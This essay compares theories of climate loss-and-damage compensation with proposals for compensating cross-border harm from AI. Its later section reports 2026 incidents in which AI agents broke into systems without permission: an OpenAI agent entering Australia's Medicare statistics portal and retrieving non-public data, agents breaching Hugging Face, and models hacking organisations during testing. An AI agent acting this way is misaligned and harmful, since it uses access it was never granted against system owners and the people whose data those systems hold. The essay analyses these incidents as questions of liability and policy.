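Under corrective justice, whoever wrongfully harms someone must repair the harm. If a driver knocks down your garden wall and a neighbour pays for a new one, the driver still owes you an apology and probably owes the neighbour the money. If the driver pays for the wall himself but calls the money a present, he hasn't admitted responsibility for the damage. A payment from the climate fund combines the two cases, because its contributors include both large emitters, who resemble the driver, and small emitters, who resemble the neighbour.

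In *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, Page and Heyward (2017) argue that compensation should make victims "whole again", meaning as well off as they would have been without the loss. If a storm kills a farmer's livestock, money for new animals can do that. It is harder when the thing lost was part of a way of life. In a 2005 petition, Inuit groups complained that the caribou they hunted were declining. They could buy other food in shops, but hunting caribou was part of what made their communities distinct. In such cases, Page and Heyward would help people pursue other goals that leave them equally satisfied, though they consider this second best. Even that may fail when a burial ground is lost, and for such losses they propose apologies and memorials.

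They are fairly flexible about who pays. They do not aim to punish emitters, and they consider an international solidarity fund the most feasible route at present. If the climate fund paid for the whole harbour, they could accept that the island had its harbour back. They would have more reason to object to the start-up phase, when the island could receive at most $20 million, a tenth of the cost.

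It is not always clear how much money would fully compensate a country. According to Fill The Fund, Nepal's government puts the losses from the August 2026 flood at $2.69 billion or more, well below the $4.7 billion it says it needs to recover and rebuild. A sound new bridge can cost much more than the old one was worth. Restoring what people had also means giving a hotel owner more than a family that lived in a shack. Page and Heyward reply that governments can redistribute wealth alongside compensation or after it.

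The philosopher Laura García-Portela defends the stronger claim that the emitters themselves must pay. In *Rectifying Climate Injustice*, she argues that emitters have a duty to refrain from emissions that would infringe people's human rights, and that this duty gives rise to a duty to provide reparations when such emissions do infringe those rights. One reply, *Continuity, Attribution, and Loss and Damage*, objects that this account is indeterminate. Another, by Mintz Woo, concerns García-Portela's definition of loss and damage, which covers only people whom climate change pushes below a sufficient standard of life. That definition leaves unclear what emitters would owe a prosperous island that lost its harbour but whose people all stayed above that standard.

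### Ignorance, death and the cost to people alive today

Many philosophers excuse emissions before 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, arguing that governments could not reasonably have known what damage the emissions would do. This excuse covers the carbon dioxide emitted between 1750 and 1990, which makes up 48.6% of the total, according to *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice* (García-Portela, 2022).

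*Moral Responsibility for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (García-Portela, 2020) argues that an excuse does not cancel every duty, using an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody would make him pay as if he had been careless. But if he told the parents only that he could not have known, and showed no regret, we would think he had behaved wrongly. He owes them an acknowledgement of his part in the death.

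García-Portela adds that ignorance about the climate decreased gradually. Svante Arrhenius described the greenhouse effect of industrial emissions in 1896, Guy Callendar presented data linking carbon dioxide to rising temperatures in 1938, and President Johnson warned Congress about fossil fuels in 1965. Early emitters may have had good reasons to continue, but they chose to do so and can be asked to explain why.

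She leaves open whether they also owe money for the early emissions. She thinks they owe at least a public statement that the victims are suffering from other people's emissions and not from bad luck. Vulnerable countries have received few such statements. President Obama came close in a speech at the start of the Paris conference, quoted by García-Portela, in which he said that the United States "recognizes our role in creating this problem". But the responsibility he accepted was to do something about climate change, and less than two weeks later governments adopted the exclusion clause.

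The lorry driver is also a generous comparison for emitters since 1990, who have kept driving after seeing the child.

Another objection is that many of the emitters are dead. Sunstein and Posner (2007), in *Climate Change Justice*, argue that if nations must pay for past wrongs, many people who did nothing wrong end up compensating many people who were not victims. A British nurse born in 1995, for example, had no part in burning coal in 1890. García-Portela answers that the relevant agent is the state, which persists when its citizens die. The nurse already helps repay money that British governments borrowed before she was born, and few people think this implies that she did anything wrong.

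In *Past emissions and distributive climate duties* (2024), the philosopher Axel Gosseries is not convinced that blame can pass down in this way, and he rejects blaming people for collective decisions they could not take part in. But he accepts that courts might hold companies legally liable for past conduct, in some cases from before 1990, because companies that expect such a rule will behave better. On his view, the nurse's government could have a legal duty to pay even though she is not to blame. The objection about dead emitters is therefore much stronger against blame than against payment.

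Sunstein has since moved some way towards the other side on the facts, writing in *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice* that people in some nations are largely responsible for untold suffering in others. One can accept that and still doubt that today's citizens must pay for it.

Those citizens also bear a cost. In her 2022 article, García-Portela suggests that the objection from ignorance may really be about fairness, since people make long-term plans based on what they can legally be charged for, and an unexpected bill upsets those plans. This is why few people object to strict liability when a government announces it in advance. A chemical company that knows it must pay for any river pollution it causes, even if it wasn't careless, can take precautions, buy insurance or choose another business, but it has no such choice if the government makes the rule after the spill.

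This objection has some force against charging for the emissions of 1890. It is much weaker for recent emissions, because governments have known about the danger for decades. Its strength also depends on the size of the charge. A few dollars a year would not disrupt anyone's life plans, but a country's share of all climate damage could be much larger.

### Repayment by those who profited

Since so many emitters are dead or can be excused, some philosophers would make whoever now holds the gains pay. *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits* (Duus-Otterstrom, 2024) makes the best case for this. Betty, Clare and Dave own competing cafés. Andrew, who wants to impress Clare, spreads a false rumour that Betty's café has rats, and Betty's customers move to Clare's. Dave gains as many customers because lightning has made a tree outside his café unusually beautiful. Neither Clare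 nor Dave did anything wrong, but most people would probably say that Clare has more reason than Dave to help Betty.

Duus-Otterstrom's explanation is that Andrew's immoral plan succeeds if Clare keeps the money. Gosseries replies with a case in which Andrew only wanted to hurt Betty and had never heard of Clare. Clare gains just as much, but keeping the money no longer fulfils a plan to enrich her, so the explanation fails. It also fits climate change badly, because people mostly burned coal and oil for their own purposes, and those who did think of the future were not trying to enrich their grandchildren by harming Tuvalu.

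The principle might still be defended on the simpler ground that nobody should keep a gain that came at someone else's expense. But the gain would then have to be measured, and Duus-Otterstrom concedes that this may be too hard for greenhouse gases. Measuring what Britain gained from coal would mean estimating how rich the country would be if it had industrialised more slowly or with other fuels, and then separating coal's contribution from that of Britain's schools, courts and empire.

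The victims also gained from industrial growth. An island fisherman may own an outboard motor and have had vaccines that an industrial economy produced. If everyone who benefited must contribute, he would owe part of the cost of his own harbour. Gosseries's version of the principle avoids this by charging people only up to their net benefit, so an island that has lost more than it gained would pay nothing. But this requires estimating losses as well as gains, and the second estimate is as uncertain as the first. Gosseries himself would give the principle little weight.

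Columbia Law School's *Reparations for Specially Affected States* (2025), on Caribbean claims over slavery and genocide, draws on the theorist Robert Meister to shift the emphasis from proving losses to identifying unjust enrichment. That could help where nobody recorded what the victims lost. It helps less in the climate case, because engineers can estimate the cost of a harbour more easily than economists can estimate the gains from two centuries of cheap energy.

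Charging beneficiaries also fails to avoid the two problems it was meant to avoid. García-Portela points out that people who innocently inherited the gains have built their lives around them, so a demand to hand them over is as unexpected as a bill for their ancestors' emissions. The money would go to the island rather than to victims of an earthquake because the gains and the damage came from the same emissions, so the island still has to show that emissions contributed to the cyclone.

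### Help from those who can afford it

In *Justice for climate loss and damage*, Wallimann-Helmer (2015) separates the question of who caused a loss from the question of who should now remedy it, and thinks the second should be answered first. Governments have to set up funds and emergency services before a disaster, and it makes little sense to limit these to people whose losses come from human-made warming. Poverty and weak health systems also make a storm more harmful, so the emitters' share of the harm is difficult to isolate.

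Ghosh and Kumar (2025) explain in *The Loss and Damage Fund* that the Indian part of the Sundarbans, a delta shared with Bangladesh, is shrinking partly because the sea is rising and partly because an upstream barrage traps the sediment that used to replenish it. Under corrective justice, a family whose field has disappeared could recover only part of its value from emitters, while under Wallimann-Helmer's approach it could get help with the whole loss. Ghosh and Kumar prefer to reserve the climate fund for human-caused climate change and pay for other disasters from other sources, which would split the family's claim in two.

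Wallimann-Helmer holds that contributing is a duty rather than charity, and that countries with more money or better technology owe more. He would also count past emissions. In principle, a government could calculate its contribution from its national income as precisely as from its emissions. Governments can choose how much to give only because contributions were made voluntary. The climate fund has adopted the language of solidarity but not the duty to contribute.

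The same language lets a donor help while denying that it did anything wrong. Bright Blue, a British think tank, calls timely disaster aid a moral duty but rejects the idea that wealthy nations share "collective guilt for industrialising first". Ghosh and Kumar object that voluntary funding undermines the principle that the violator pays the victim. Wallimann-Helmer's later article, *Resilience and Nonideal Justice in Climate Loss and Damage Governance*, defends sharing responsibility by capacity and solidarity as the more reasonable course "under current political circumstances". That judgement depends on what governments will accept, and it could change if their positions changed.

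### Who would pay for the harbour

Suppose three foreign countries could share the $200 million bill for the island's harbour. One industrialised early, another late, and the third is a financial centre that emitted little but grew rich by lending to the other two. As in the earlier example, warming accounts for 40% of the damage, or $80 million. Half of all emissions came before 1990. The invented percentages in brackets are each country's share of the relevant emissions, gains or wealth.

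| Principle | Early industrialiser | Late industrialiser | Financial centre | Left for the island |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polluters pay for all emissions | $48 million (60%) | $28 million (35%) | $4 million (5%) | $120 million |
| Polluters pay only for emissions since 1990 | $12 million (30%) | $26 million (65%) | $2 million (5%) | $160 million |
| Beneficiaries pay | $40 million (50%) | $20 million (25%) | $20 million (25%) | $120 million |
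| Countries pay according to wealth | $80 million (40%) | $50 million (25%) | $70 million (35%) | Nothing |
| Polluters pay for the part due to warming, and wealth decides the rest | $96 million | $58 million | $46 million | Nothing |
| Voluntary fund, at the start-up limit | Its own choice | Its own choice | Its own choice | At least $180 million |

Each country can find a principle that reduces what it has to pay. Early industrialisers pay least if emissions before 1990 don't count, late industrialisers if beneficiaries pay, and financial centres if polluters pay. Even when a government sincerely believes in one of these principles, that principle will often save it money.

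The polluter-pays principle best explains why emitters in particular owe the island something, but it yields at most $80 million, because the cyclone would have done some of the damage anyway. The island receives much more if wealthy countries must also pay for the rest of the damage, and Wallimann-Helmer allows this combination. The voluntary fund leaves the island worse off than any of the compulsory principles, including the one that excuses half of all emissions.

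### The practical case for dropping liability

Some scholars think a demand for justice can leave the victims worse off. Posner and Weisbach argue in *Climate Change Justice* that the best and possibly the only way to get an effective climate treaty is to leave out redistribution and historical wrongs. Posner and Sunstein warn in *Justice and Climate Change* that insisting on a principled allocation of emission permits may make agreement impossible, with disastrous results for the poorest nations. They do not oppose helping those nations, and wrote in a 2008 article for the Cato Institute that they would not object if the United States showed some altruism.

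These arguments are mainly about treaties to cut emissions. A poor country might sensibly set aside a claim about the past in return for cuts that spare it a worse cyclone. In negotiations over who pays for the last cyclone, the country gives up one claim to money in the hope of getting money another way. That is worth doing only if it gets more money or gets it sooner.

The climate record offers some support for payment without liability. Developed countries agreed to create the climate fund only after an understanding that excluded liability, and lawsuits against emitters have taken years without producing compensation. Courts may also favour the wrong claimants. *The ethics of climate change loss and damage*, a survey of the debate by Düvel and García-Portela, reports the concern that people who most need compensation are the least able to sue for it. But the fund has also been slow to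 pay, which reduces the advantage of avoiding a ten-year trial.

Nobody can rerun the negotiations with liability included. A review of Posner and Weisbach's book in the Englewood Review similarly calls their central claim difficult to prove in the near term. In *Climate Justice*, another review of the book, Farber grants that overly aggressive ethical claims could derail an agreement, but thinks that Posner and Weisbach give justice too little weight and that the developed world has a special responsibility.

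Voluntary payment also does little to deter further harm. Suppose warming causes $400 billion of damage a year in developing countries, and one country has caused 5% of that warming. If polluters had to pay, it would owe $20 billion a year, and every further tonne it emitted would add to that debt. As things are, it can offer the fund $20 million whether its emissions rise or fall. Liability can't deter emissions that have already happened. But if governments and companies see that past emitters paid almost nothing, they have little reason to expect to pay for what they emit now.

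When donors describe their money as aid, they do not acknowledge why the victims need it. For some claimants, this is a large part of the grievance. Toussaint (2025), writing in the *African Human Rights Yearbook*, traces today's carbon-intensive economies to the colonial systems that exploited Africans, and wants climate reparations to confront that history, which a grant for a harbour does not do. A government could apologise separately, since the exclusion clause does not forbid it, but its lawyers would probably warn that a claimant might quote the apology in court.

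### A compulsory levy without fault

Düvel and García-Portela describe an "insurance-based" approach that lies between compensation and solidarity. Polluters would have to pay into a common pool, and people harmed by environmental disasters could draw on it without proving that climate change was the cause or that a government had been careless. If the levy applied only to future emissions, every contributor would know the charge in advance, as the chemical company does, so the objections about ignorance and dead emitters would largely disappear.

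Even a levy of $1 a tonne would raise about $33 billion a year, about forty times the total governments have pledged to the climate fund. This estimate is based on IPCC figures in the same survey, which put carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 to 2019 at about 1,000 billion tonnes, or some 33 billion tonnes a year. Unlike the island states' 1991 formula, the levy would also let a country pay less for every tonne it avoided, whatever other countries did.

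Dividing the bill by current emissions alone can be unfair to countries that industrialised late. Suppose the late industrialiser now produces 70% of the three countries' emissions, the early one 25% and the financial centre 5%. They would pay $140 million, $50 million and $10 million to rebuild the harbour. The late industrialiser could fairly object that its share of the bill was twice its share of all emissions since 1850. Dividing half the bill by wealth, as in the 1991 formula, would reduce its payment to $95 million and raise the others' to $65 million and $40 million. Governments could also exempt what the philosopher Henry Shue calls subsistence emissions, which people cannot avoid if they are to secure a livelihood.

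Such a levy would preserve the duty to pay and much of the deterrence. It would not provide the acknowledgement that García-Portela thinks early emitters owe, and she and Düvel say in their survey that it might still fail to treat loss and damage as a specific injustice. The island would still get its harbour back, and it could keep seeking an apology.

The harder problem is getting governments to agree to a levy without blame. Industrialised countries refused a similar levy, the pool that island states proposed in 1991. Removing blame may be necessary to get payers to negotiate, but in 1991 it was not enough to make them accept a levy when they could not set the amount themselves.

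## Proposals for compensating people harmed abroad by AI, 2020 to 2026

No government appears to have publicly asked for compensation for harm that a foreign AI system did on its territory, and none appears to have offered any. Most proposals since 2020 would either share the profits or benefits of AI with poorer countries, whether or not AI has harmed anyone there, or make somebody pay for harm. Few of the second kind were written with victims in other countries in mind.

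| Date | Proposal | When money is due | Harm or gains | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–2020 | Windfall clause | When an AI firm makes extreme profits | Gains | A model for firms to adopt if they wish |
| 2022 | EU AI liability directive | When someone's fault causes harm through an AI system | Harm | The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 |
| 2024 | Revised EU product liability directive | When a defective product, including software, injures a person | Harm | Covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 |
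| 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | It fixes no payment, but states must provide remedies for human rights violations | Harm | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| 2024 | UN Global Fund for AI | When a poorer country needs help to build AI capacity | Gains | No reported launch by early December 2026 |
| 2025–2026 | Insurance modelled on nuclear power | When an AI system causes harm, with or without fault | Harm | Under discussion |

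### A promise to give away extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause*, a paper released in December 2019 and presented at a conference in early 2020, proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits they could earn only through "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". A firm that signs pays nothing unless it earns such profits.

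Suppose a firm promises to give away a fifth of whatever it earns above $500 billion in a year (both figures are invented). It would give away $40 billion if it earned $700 billion, and nothing if it earned $400 billion.

The donated money should benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to reducing any downsides of the AI that earned it. Harm therefore affects how the money is spent, but it doesn't trigger a payment. If the firm's software wiped a Kenyan hospital's records in a year of ordinary profits, the hospital would receive nothing under the clause, and even in a windfall year it would have no claim of its own.

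Of the four grounds for payment, this proposal is closest to having profited from the activity. Most attempts to use that ground for climate damage fail because nobody can say how much a country such as Britain gained from coal. This proposal avoids that problem because a firm's accounts show what it earned last year. But each firm can choose whether to sign.

### European rules on harm

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people who sue over harm from AI. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused what the system did. The directive would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating a new duty to pay. In early 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal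 because it foresaw no agreement.

The EU adopted a revised product liability directive in 2024. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court may presume the defect or the causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

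Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or the loss of data that they did not use professionally. A foreign ministry could not claim for files that an AI system destroyed, nor could a person claim for purely financial loss or a violation of privacy.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a London School of Economics paper, Tran (2026) sees both directives as signs that lawmakers recognise a gap in the law on AI harm. Tran also observes that the debate is still mainly national, which leaves out people harmed from abroad. The product liability directive illustrates this.

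If a French company's medical chatbot gave a patient in Ghana dangerous advice, she could sue the company in France, where it is based. But under the EU's rules on which country's law applies, a French court would normally use Ghanaian law if the company had marketed the chatbot in Ghana. The directive would then not help her, because it works through the laws of EU members. French law might apply in exceptional cases, for example if the company could not reasonably have foreseen that anyone would market the product in Ghana. If the developer were American, an EU court would usually have no reason to hear the case. Victims of Typhoon Rai are in a similar position to the patient suing in France, because the English court is to apply Philippine law to their claim against Shell.

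The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires states to ensure accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations resulting from AI systems, but only as far as their existing international obligations require a remedy and in a way that fits their own legal systems. The convention does not set an amount of compensation or create a fund. It also leaves each state considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies, which build most advanced AI.

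### The UN's fund for AI

In September 2024 a UN advisory body on AI recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", meaning the gap between countries that can develop and use AI and those that can't. The same month governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, in which they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the fund recommendation into account (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*).

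Governments included the word "voluntary" in their original request for AI, whereas in the climate talks the words "on a voluntary basis" came out of a long dispute about who owed what. The plan that followed, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), envisages a fund with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help countries with few experts, little computing power and unreliable electricity reach a basic level of skills, data, computing and models. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

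Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money, according to their capacity. The plan also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. If the platforms that joined handled $6 trillion a year in such transactions (an invented figure), they would give $600 million a year at the lower rate and $3 billion at the higher.

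The plan recommends donations, citing an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But in countries such as France, that charge is a tax passengers cannot decline, so its success is better evidence for a small compulsory levy than for donations.

Two other features of the fund would suit building capacity but not compensating victims. It could close once it had met its goals, whereas harm from AI may continue for as long as people use it. Its money would also go first to the countries with the least AI capacity, which are not necessarily those that AI harms most. The plan mentions "access to effective remedies" only as something each country should build into its own legal system as it advances. A country harmed by a foreign developer would receive help to improve its courts, but no assurance that those courts could hold the developer accountable.

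UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the fund again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026). His target was now $3 billion, the top of the earlier range. United Nations in India quotes him as saying that this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. He also appealed to the companies' self-interest, saying that wider use of AI would benefit the businesses that build it.

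Delegations from 163 countries discussed AI in Geneva in July 2026, at the first session of a new UN dialogue. The official summary includes calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, likewise asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

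Participants at a separate meeting in Geneva went further and pressed for workable "accountability, liability, and remedy mechanisms" and training for judges to apply them. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, which summarises the discussion, does not identify the participants as governments, so this was not a state's demand for compensation. The participants also called financing the "least-discussed dimension" of the AI divide. By early December 2026, there were no prominent reports that the fund had opened or received any pledges. The next session of the UN dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

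### Tran's four kinds of harm

Tran's January 2026 paper focuses on compensating third parties whom AI harms across borders. It adapts Louis Pauly's scheme, which sorts risks by complexity and by how long response and compensation take.

| Kind of risk | General example | AI example | Who usually deals with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple and short-term | An accident with known victims and measurable losses | A chatbot's false answer costs somebody money | Private insurers |
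| Simple and long-term | An accident at a nuclear power station | No specific example | Private insurers, with the state covering the largest losses |
| Complex and sudden | A global financial crisis | An AI system sets off a military escalation or attacks essential infrastructure | Governments and international institutions acting in an emergency |
| Complex and gradual | Damage to the environment | Biased systems slowly change social norms, or false information erodes shared knowledge | Often nobody, because each government expects others to bear the cost |

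Insurers have begun to sell cover for losses from chatbot errors. But even a claim for simple harm can be hard for a victim abroad to pursue. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not sue, and the episode left open which court should hear such a claim and under what law.

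Another of Tran's examples is a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's model. If the chatbot gives wrong advice, the local firm is the more obvious defendant, and it is unsettled whether the American company also owes anything. The same model may also be running in banks, hospitals and armies, so one defect could cause several of the four kinds of harm at once. The classification is therefore more useful for sorting claims after an accident than for deciding in advance which scheme should cover a particular model.

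### The schemes Tran compares

During the Covid-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people in poorer countries injured by vaccines, without requiring proof of fault. They covered people in war zones and in countries with weak courts, and they spared manufacturers the risk of lawsuits in many countries at once. Of the schemes in the paper, these programmes seem closest to what a foreign victim of AI would want.

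Tran thinks that no-fault compensation suits AI, because fault and causation are often hard to prove, but doubts that governments should pay for it. Vaccines protected the public, whereas private companies develop AI largely for profit. If governments covered the damage, taxpayers would bear the losses while shareholders kept the gains. Companies might also take less care, and governments might compete to regulate them less. Tran sees a better case for public money where the state deploys the AI or helps develop it.

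The paper also considers the International Monetary Fund as a model for dealing with sudden and complex harm, since it lets governments respond together to a financial crisis. The IMF is a less helpful model for compensation because it mainly lends to governments, which have to repay it, and does not pay the people who lost their savings.

Nuclear power offers a more complete model. The island states took their 1991 formula from its layered scheme, in which the operator is strictly liable. Tran cites a November 2025 *Financial Times* article reporting that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted governments to force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance. Such a rule would create a duty to pay for harm, though foreign victims would benefit only if the policy covered them.

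Tran sees several obstacles to copying the nuclear model:

- Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind requires.
- The European nuclear convention requires at least €700 million of private cover and €500 million of national cover. Similar thresholds for AI could shut out countries with little capital or weak insurance markets.
- A nuclear plant has one operator that can usually afford insurance. An AI product may involve many firms, and the one nearest the victim may be a start-up that could not pay.
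- Putting all liability on one party lets others off even if they were negligent. Germany and Austria objected to this when governments drafted the nuclear convention.
- Some harm takes many years to appear, and the nuclear rules generally limit property claims to ten years.

These are mainly design problems. Governments could, for instance, exempt small firms or place liability on the developer of the underlying model. Tran considers choosing a liable party close to "practically infeasible". That seems right for a harm such as the slow erosion of trustworthy information, but too pessimistic when a single company's system breaks into a foreign computer.

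Tran's political objection is harder to answer. The United States and China are competing to lead in AI, and each may fear that liability would slow its own firms more than its rival's. Governments may also prefer to let people abroad bear the risk. For these reasons Tran proposes no particular institution, but expects that an effective system would probably combine strict liability, pooled compensation funds and international risk-sharing.

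Events later in 2026 mostly support this caution. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the two countries reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, so some agreement is possible despite their rivalry. But at a Security Council meeting on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance". A compulsory international fund for victims would be hard to reconcile with that position.

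### Comparisons with climate loss and damage

Direct comparisons between AI harm and climate loss and damage are hard to find, although less prominent work may well contain some. Tran comes close, grouping gradual AI harm with environmental damage and noting that private insurance cannot absorb the risks of climate change. Tran then uses international climate policy as a warning, because disputes over "responsibility, enforcement, and resource allocation" have obstructed cooperation there. But Tran does not mention loss and damage, the exclusion clause or the climate fund, or consider whether governments might pay for AI harm while denying that they owe anything.

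In September 2026, Guterres also named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He was comparing their seriousness and made no claim about compensation. When the United Nations looked for models for its AI fund, the models it described in most detail came from global health, including the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. This fits a plan to support development rather than to compensate for damage.

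### What Australia asked for

Until 2026, there was little evidence of what a government would demand if a foreign company's AI harmed it. On 19 June that year, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it without the usual safeguards of its public models. A timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

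Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay, as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports, and promised that there would "obviously be legal consequences". By November his government had decided what it wanted:

- a regulator able to impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that break safety rules or are slow to report incidents
- independent checks of AI models
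- changes to the criminal law, possibly including an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm

None of the Australian measures reported in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) would compensate anyone. A penalty punishes a company for breaking a rule, and the state normally keeps the money, whatever the victim lost. The government also directed its response at OpenAI rather than at the United States, the source state.

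Australia probably did not ask for compensation partly because there was little damage. Albanese called the direct implications minor, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had read patients' records. Australia could perhaps have claimed the cost of investigating the breach and securing the portal. Its choice is therefore weak evidence of what a government would ask for if an AI system shut down the country's hospitals for a week.

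The breach suggests that tracing harm to an AI developer can sometimes be much easier than tracing a flood to an oil company. The agent, the date and the target were all in OpenAI's own records. Proving fault looked harder. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), said that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company that deployed the agent had intent or knowledge, which is very difficult if the agent did something nobody had directed or foreseen.

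American lawyers faced the same question after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) cites Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti, who compares the developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Nelson's comparison depends on the owner's carelessness. Under the stricter traditional English rule, the owner paid for the damage even if he had locked the cage. If states applied that rule to AI agents, a foreign victim would have to prove only the damage and its source.

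California sued OpenAI on 16 November over alleged breaches by its agents, seeking a court order and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The complaint cites a July incident involving about 700 agents. At one violation per agent, the penalty for that incident would be about $1.75 million. Australia plans to legislate on AI safety in 2027.

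## How far an AI negotiation would follow the climate one

After more than thirty years of climate talks, the injured countries have a small voluntary fund, and the countries that pay into it have admitted no legal duty to do so. Countries injured by foreign AI systems might well end up with a similar arrangement. Governments have not yet negotiated over harm from foreign AI, so any forecast must be inferred from other cases, and climate change is only one of them. After an oil spill or a nuclear accident, for example, foreign victims can often claim from companies and funds that are obliged to pay.

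Five circumstances did the most to shape the climate bargain. The countries expected to pay could veto any decision. Many countries and companies had contributed to the harm, which developed slowly and in combination with other causes. The potential compensation had no upper limit, and the countries seeking it had little bargaining power.

### Whether the same circumstances hold for AI

The countries asked to pay would have at least as strong a veto over an AI agreement as they have in climate talks. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, and a treaty cannot bind either country unless that country joins. At a climate COP, developing countries can also block the result, which helped them win the loss and damage fund in 2022. The UN's new dialogue on AI ends in a summary by its co-chairs, so developing countries have no decision to block there.

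The veto is probably harder to overcome with so few source states. When the EU gave way on the climate fund, it left the United States with fewer allies. An EU offer on AI would have less effect, because European companies build few of the most advanced systems and the EU would mostly be offering to pay for harm done by American and Chinese ones. In principle, two governments could agree faster than two hundred, and if both accepted the same levy, neither would fall behind the other. But each would have to trust the other to collect it, and the White House's science adviser has warned against "global governance" of AI.

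AI differs most from climate change in the number of contributors, at least for some kinds of harm. A typhoon victim who wins against Shell can expect to recover very little of the loss, because Shell's share of emissions is small. A single developer may be responsible for an entire AI incident. OpenAI's own records showed which agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, but Australia learned of the breach only when the company reported it. A poorer country with fewer investigators might never have learned of it.

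Tracing harm is much harder when a developer releases a model for anyone to download, because other firms adapt it and nobody has a complete record of who is running which copy. A claimant's position is then closer to that of a farmer trying to identify which power station is responsible for a flood.

An AI failure can also be sudden. If a faulty agent shuts down a port's computers for a day, the port authority can estimate the lost revenue by comparing it with the day before, without needing a climate model. The loss may still have several causes. A criminal may have directed the agent, or the port may have put off a security update for two years, and a court would have to decide how much of the loss to attribute to each. Slow AI harm is harder to establish. If false information gradually weakens public trust in a country's elections, AI is one influence among many, and the government can't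 measure the change as directly as an island state can measure sea level.

The potential cost of climate compensation alarmed the countries that would have had to pay it, partly because so much of the damage was already unavoidable. A government that accepted liability in 2015 would have been liable for emissions it could no longer prevent. AI has no backlog of harm on that scale. Governments could limit a rule to future incidents, so that developers would know about it in advance. This is probably the best reason to expect a different result, though it will weaken with each year that harm accumulates without a rule.

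Future losses might still be enormous. Tran thinks the worst AI harms would exceed what any single state could remedy, and no developer would willingly accept unlimited liability for them. The large companies could afford to pay up to some limit, as the UN Secretary-General pointed out when he appealed for the AI fund, but they might not be willing to. RWE resisted even Saúl Luciano Lliuya's very small claim because other claims might follow.

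Poor countries would have as little leverage over AI as they had over emissions, except over companies that want to sell their products there. Those companies have to obey local law, so a government can require insurance before it lets a product in. India could probably insist on this, but a developer might respond to the same demand from Tuvalu by not selling there. The requirement also wouldn't help against an AI agent that breaks in from abroad.

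AI also harms rich countries, which have markets, courts and regulators that developers cannot ignore. This makes some rule more likely, but victims in poor countries benefit only when those in rich countries want an international rule for themselves. Australia responded to the Medicare breach by planning penalties at home, and the EU's product liability directive would seldom help a patient in Ghana.

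Finally, source states could argue that AI benefits the countries it harms. A clinic that loses its records to an AI agent may also have been using AI to read X-rays. Source states might offer cheaper access to AI instead of compensation, and the planned UN fund for AI would be well suited to providing it. But fishing communities use oil too, and governments have compensated them for oil spills since the 1970s.

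### The oil-spill funds

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off south-west England and spilled 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. According to ITOPF's *Our History*, anyone claiming for oil pollution at that time generally had to prove that the shipowner had been negligent. Tanker owners responded with a voluntary compensation scheme, which ITOPF was founded in 1968 to run. Governments then made compensation a legal duty through two treaties, which they adopted in 1969 and 1971 and revised in 1992.

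*Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) contains the treaty texts that set out how victims get paid. It comes from the IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental bodies that run the compensation scheme.

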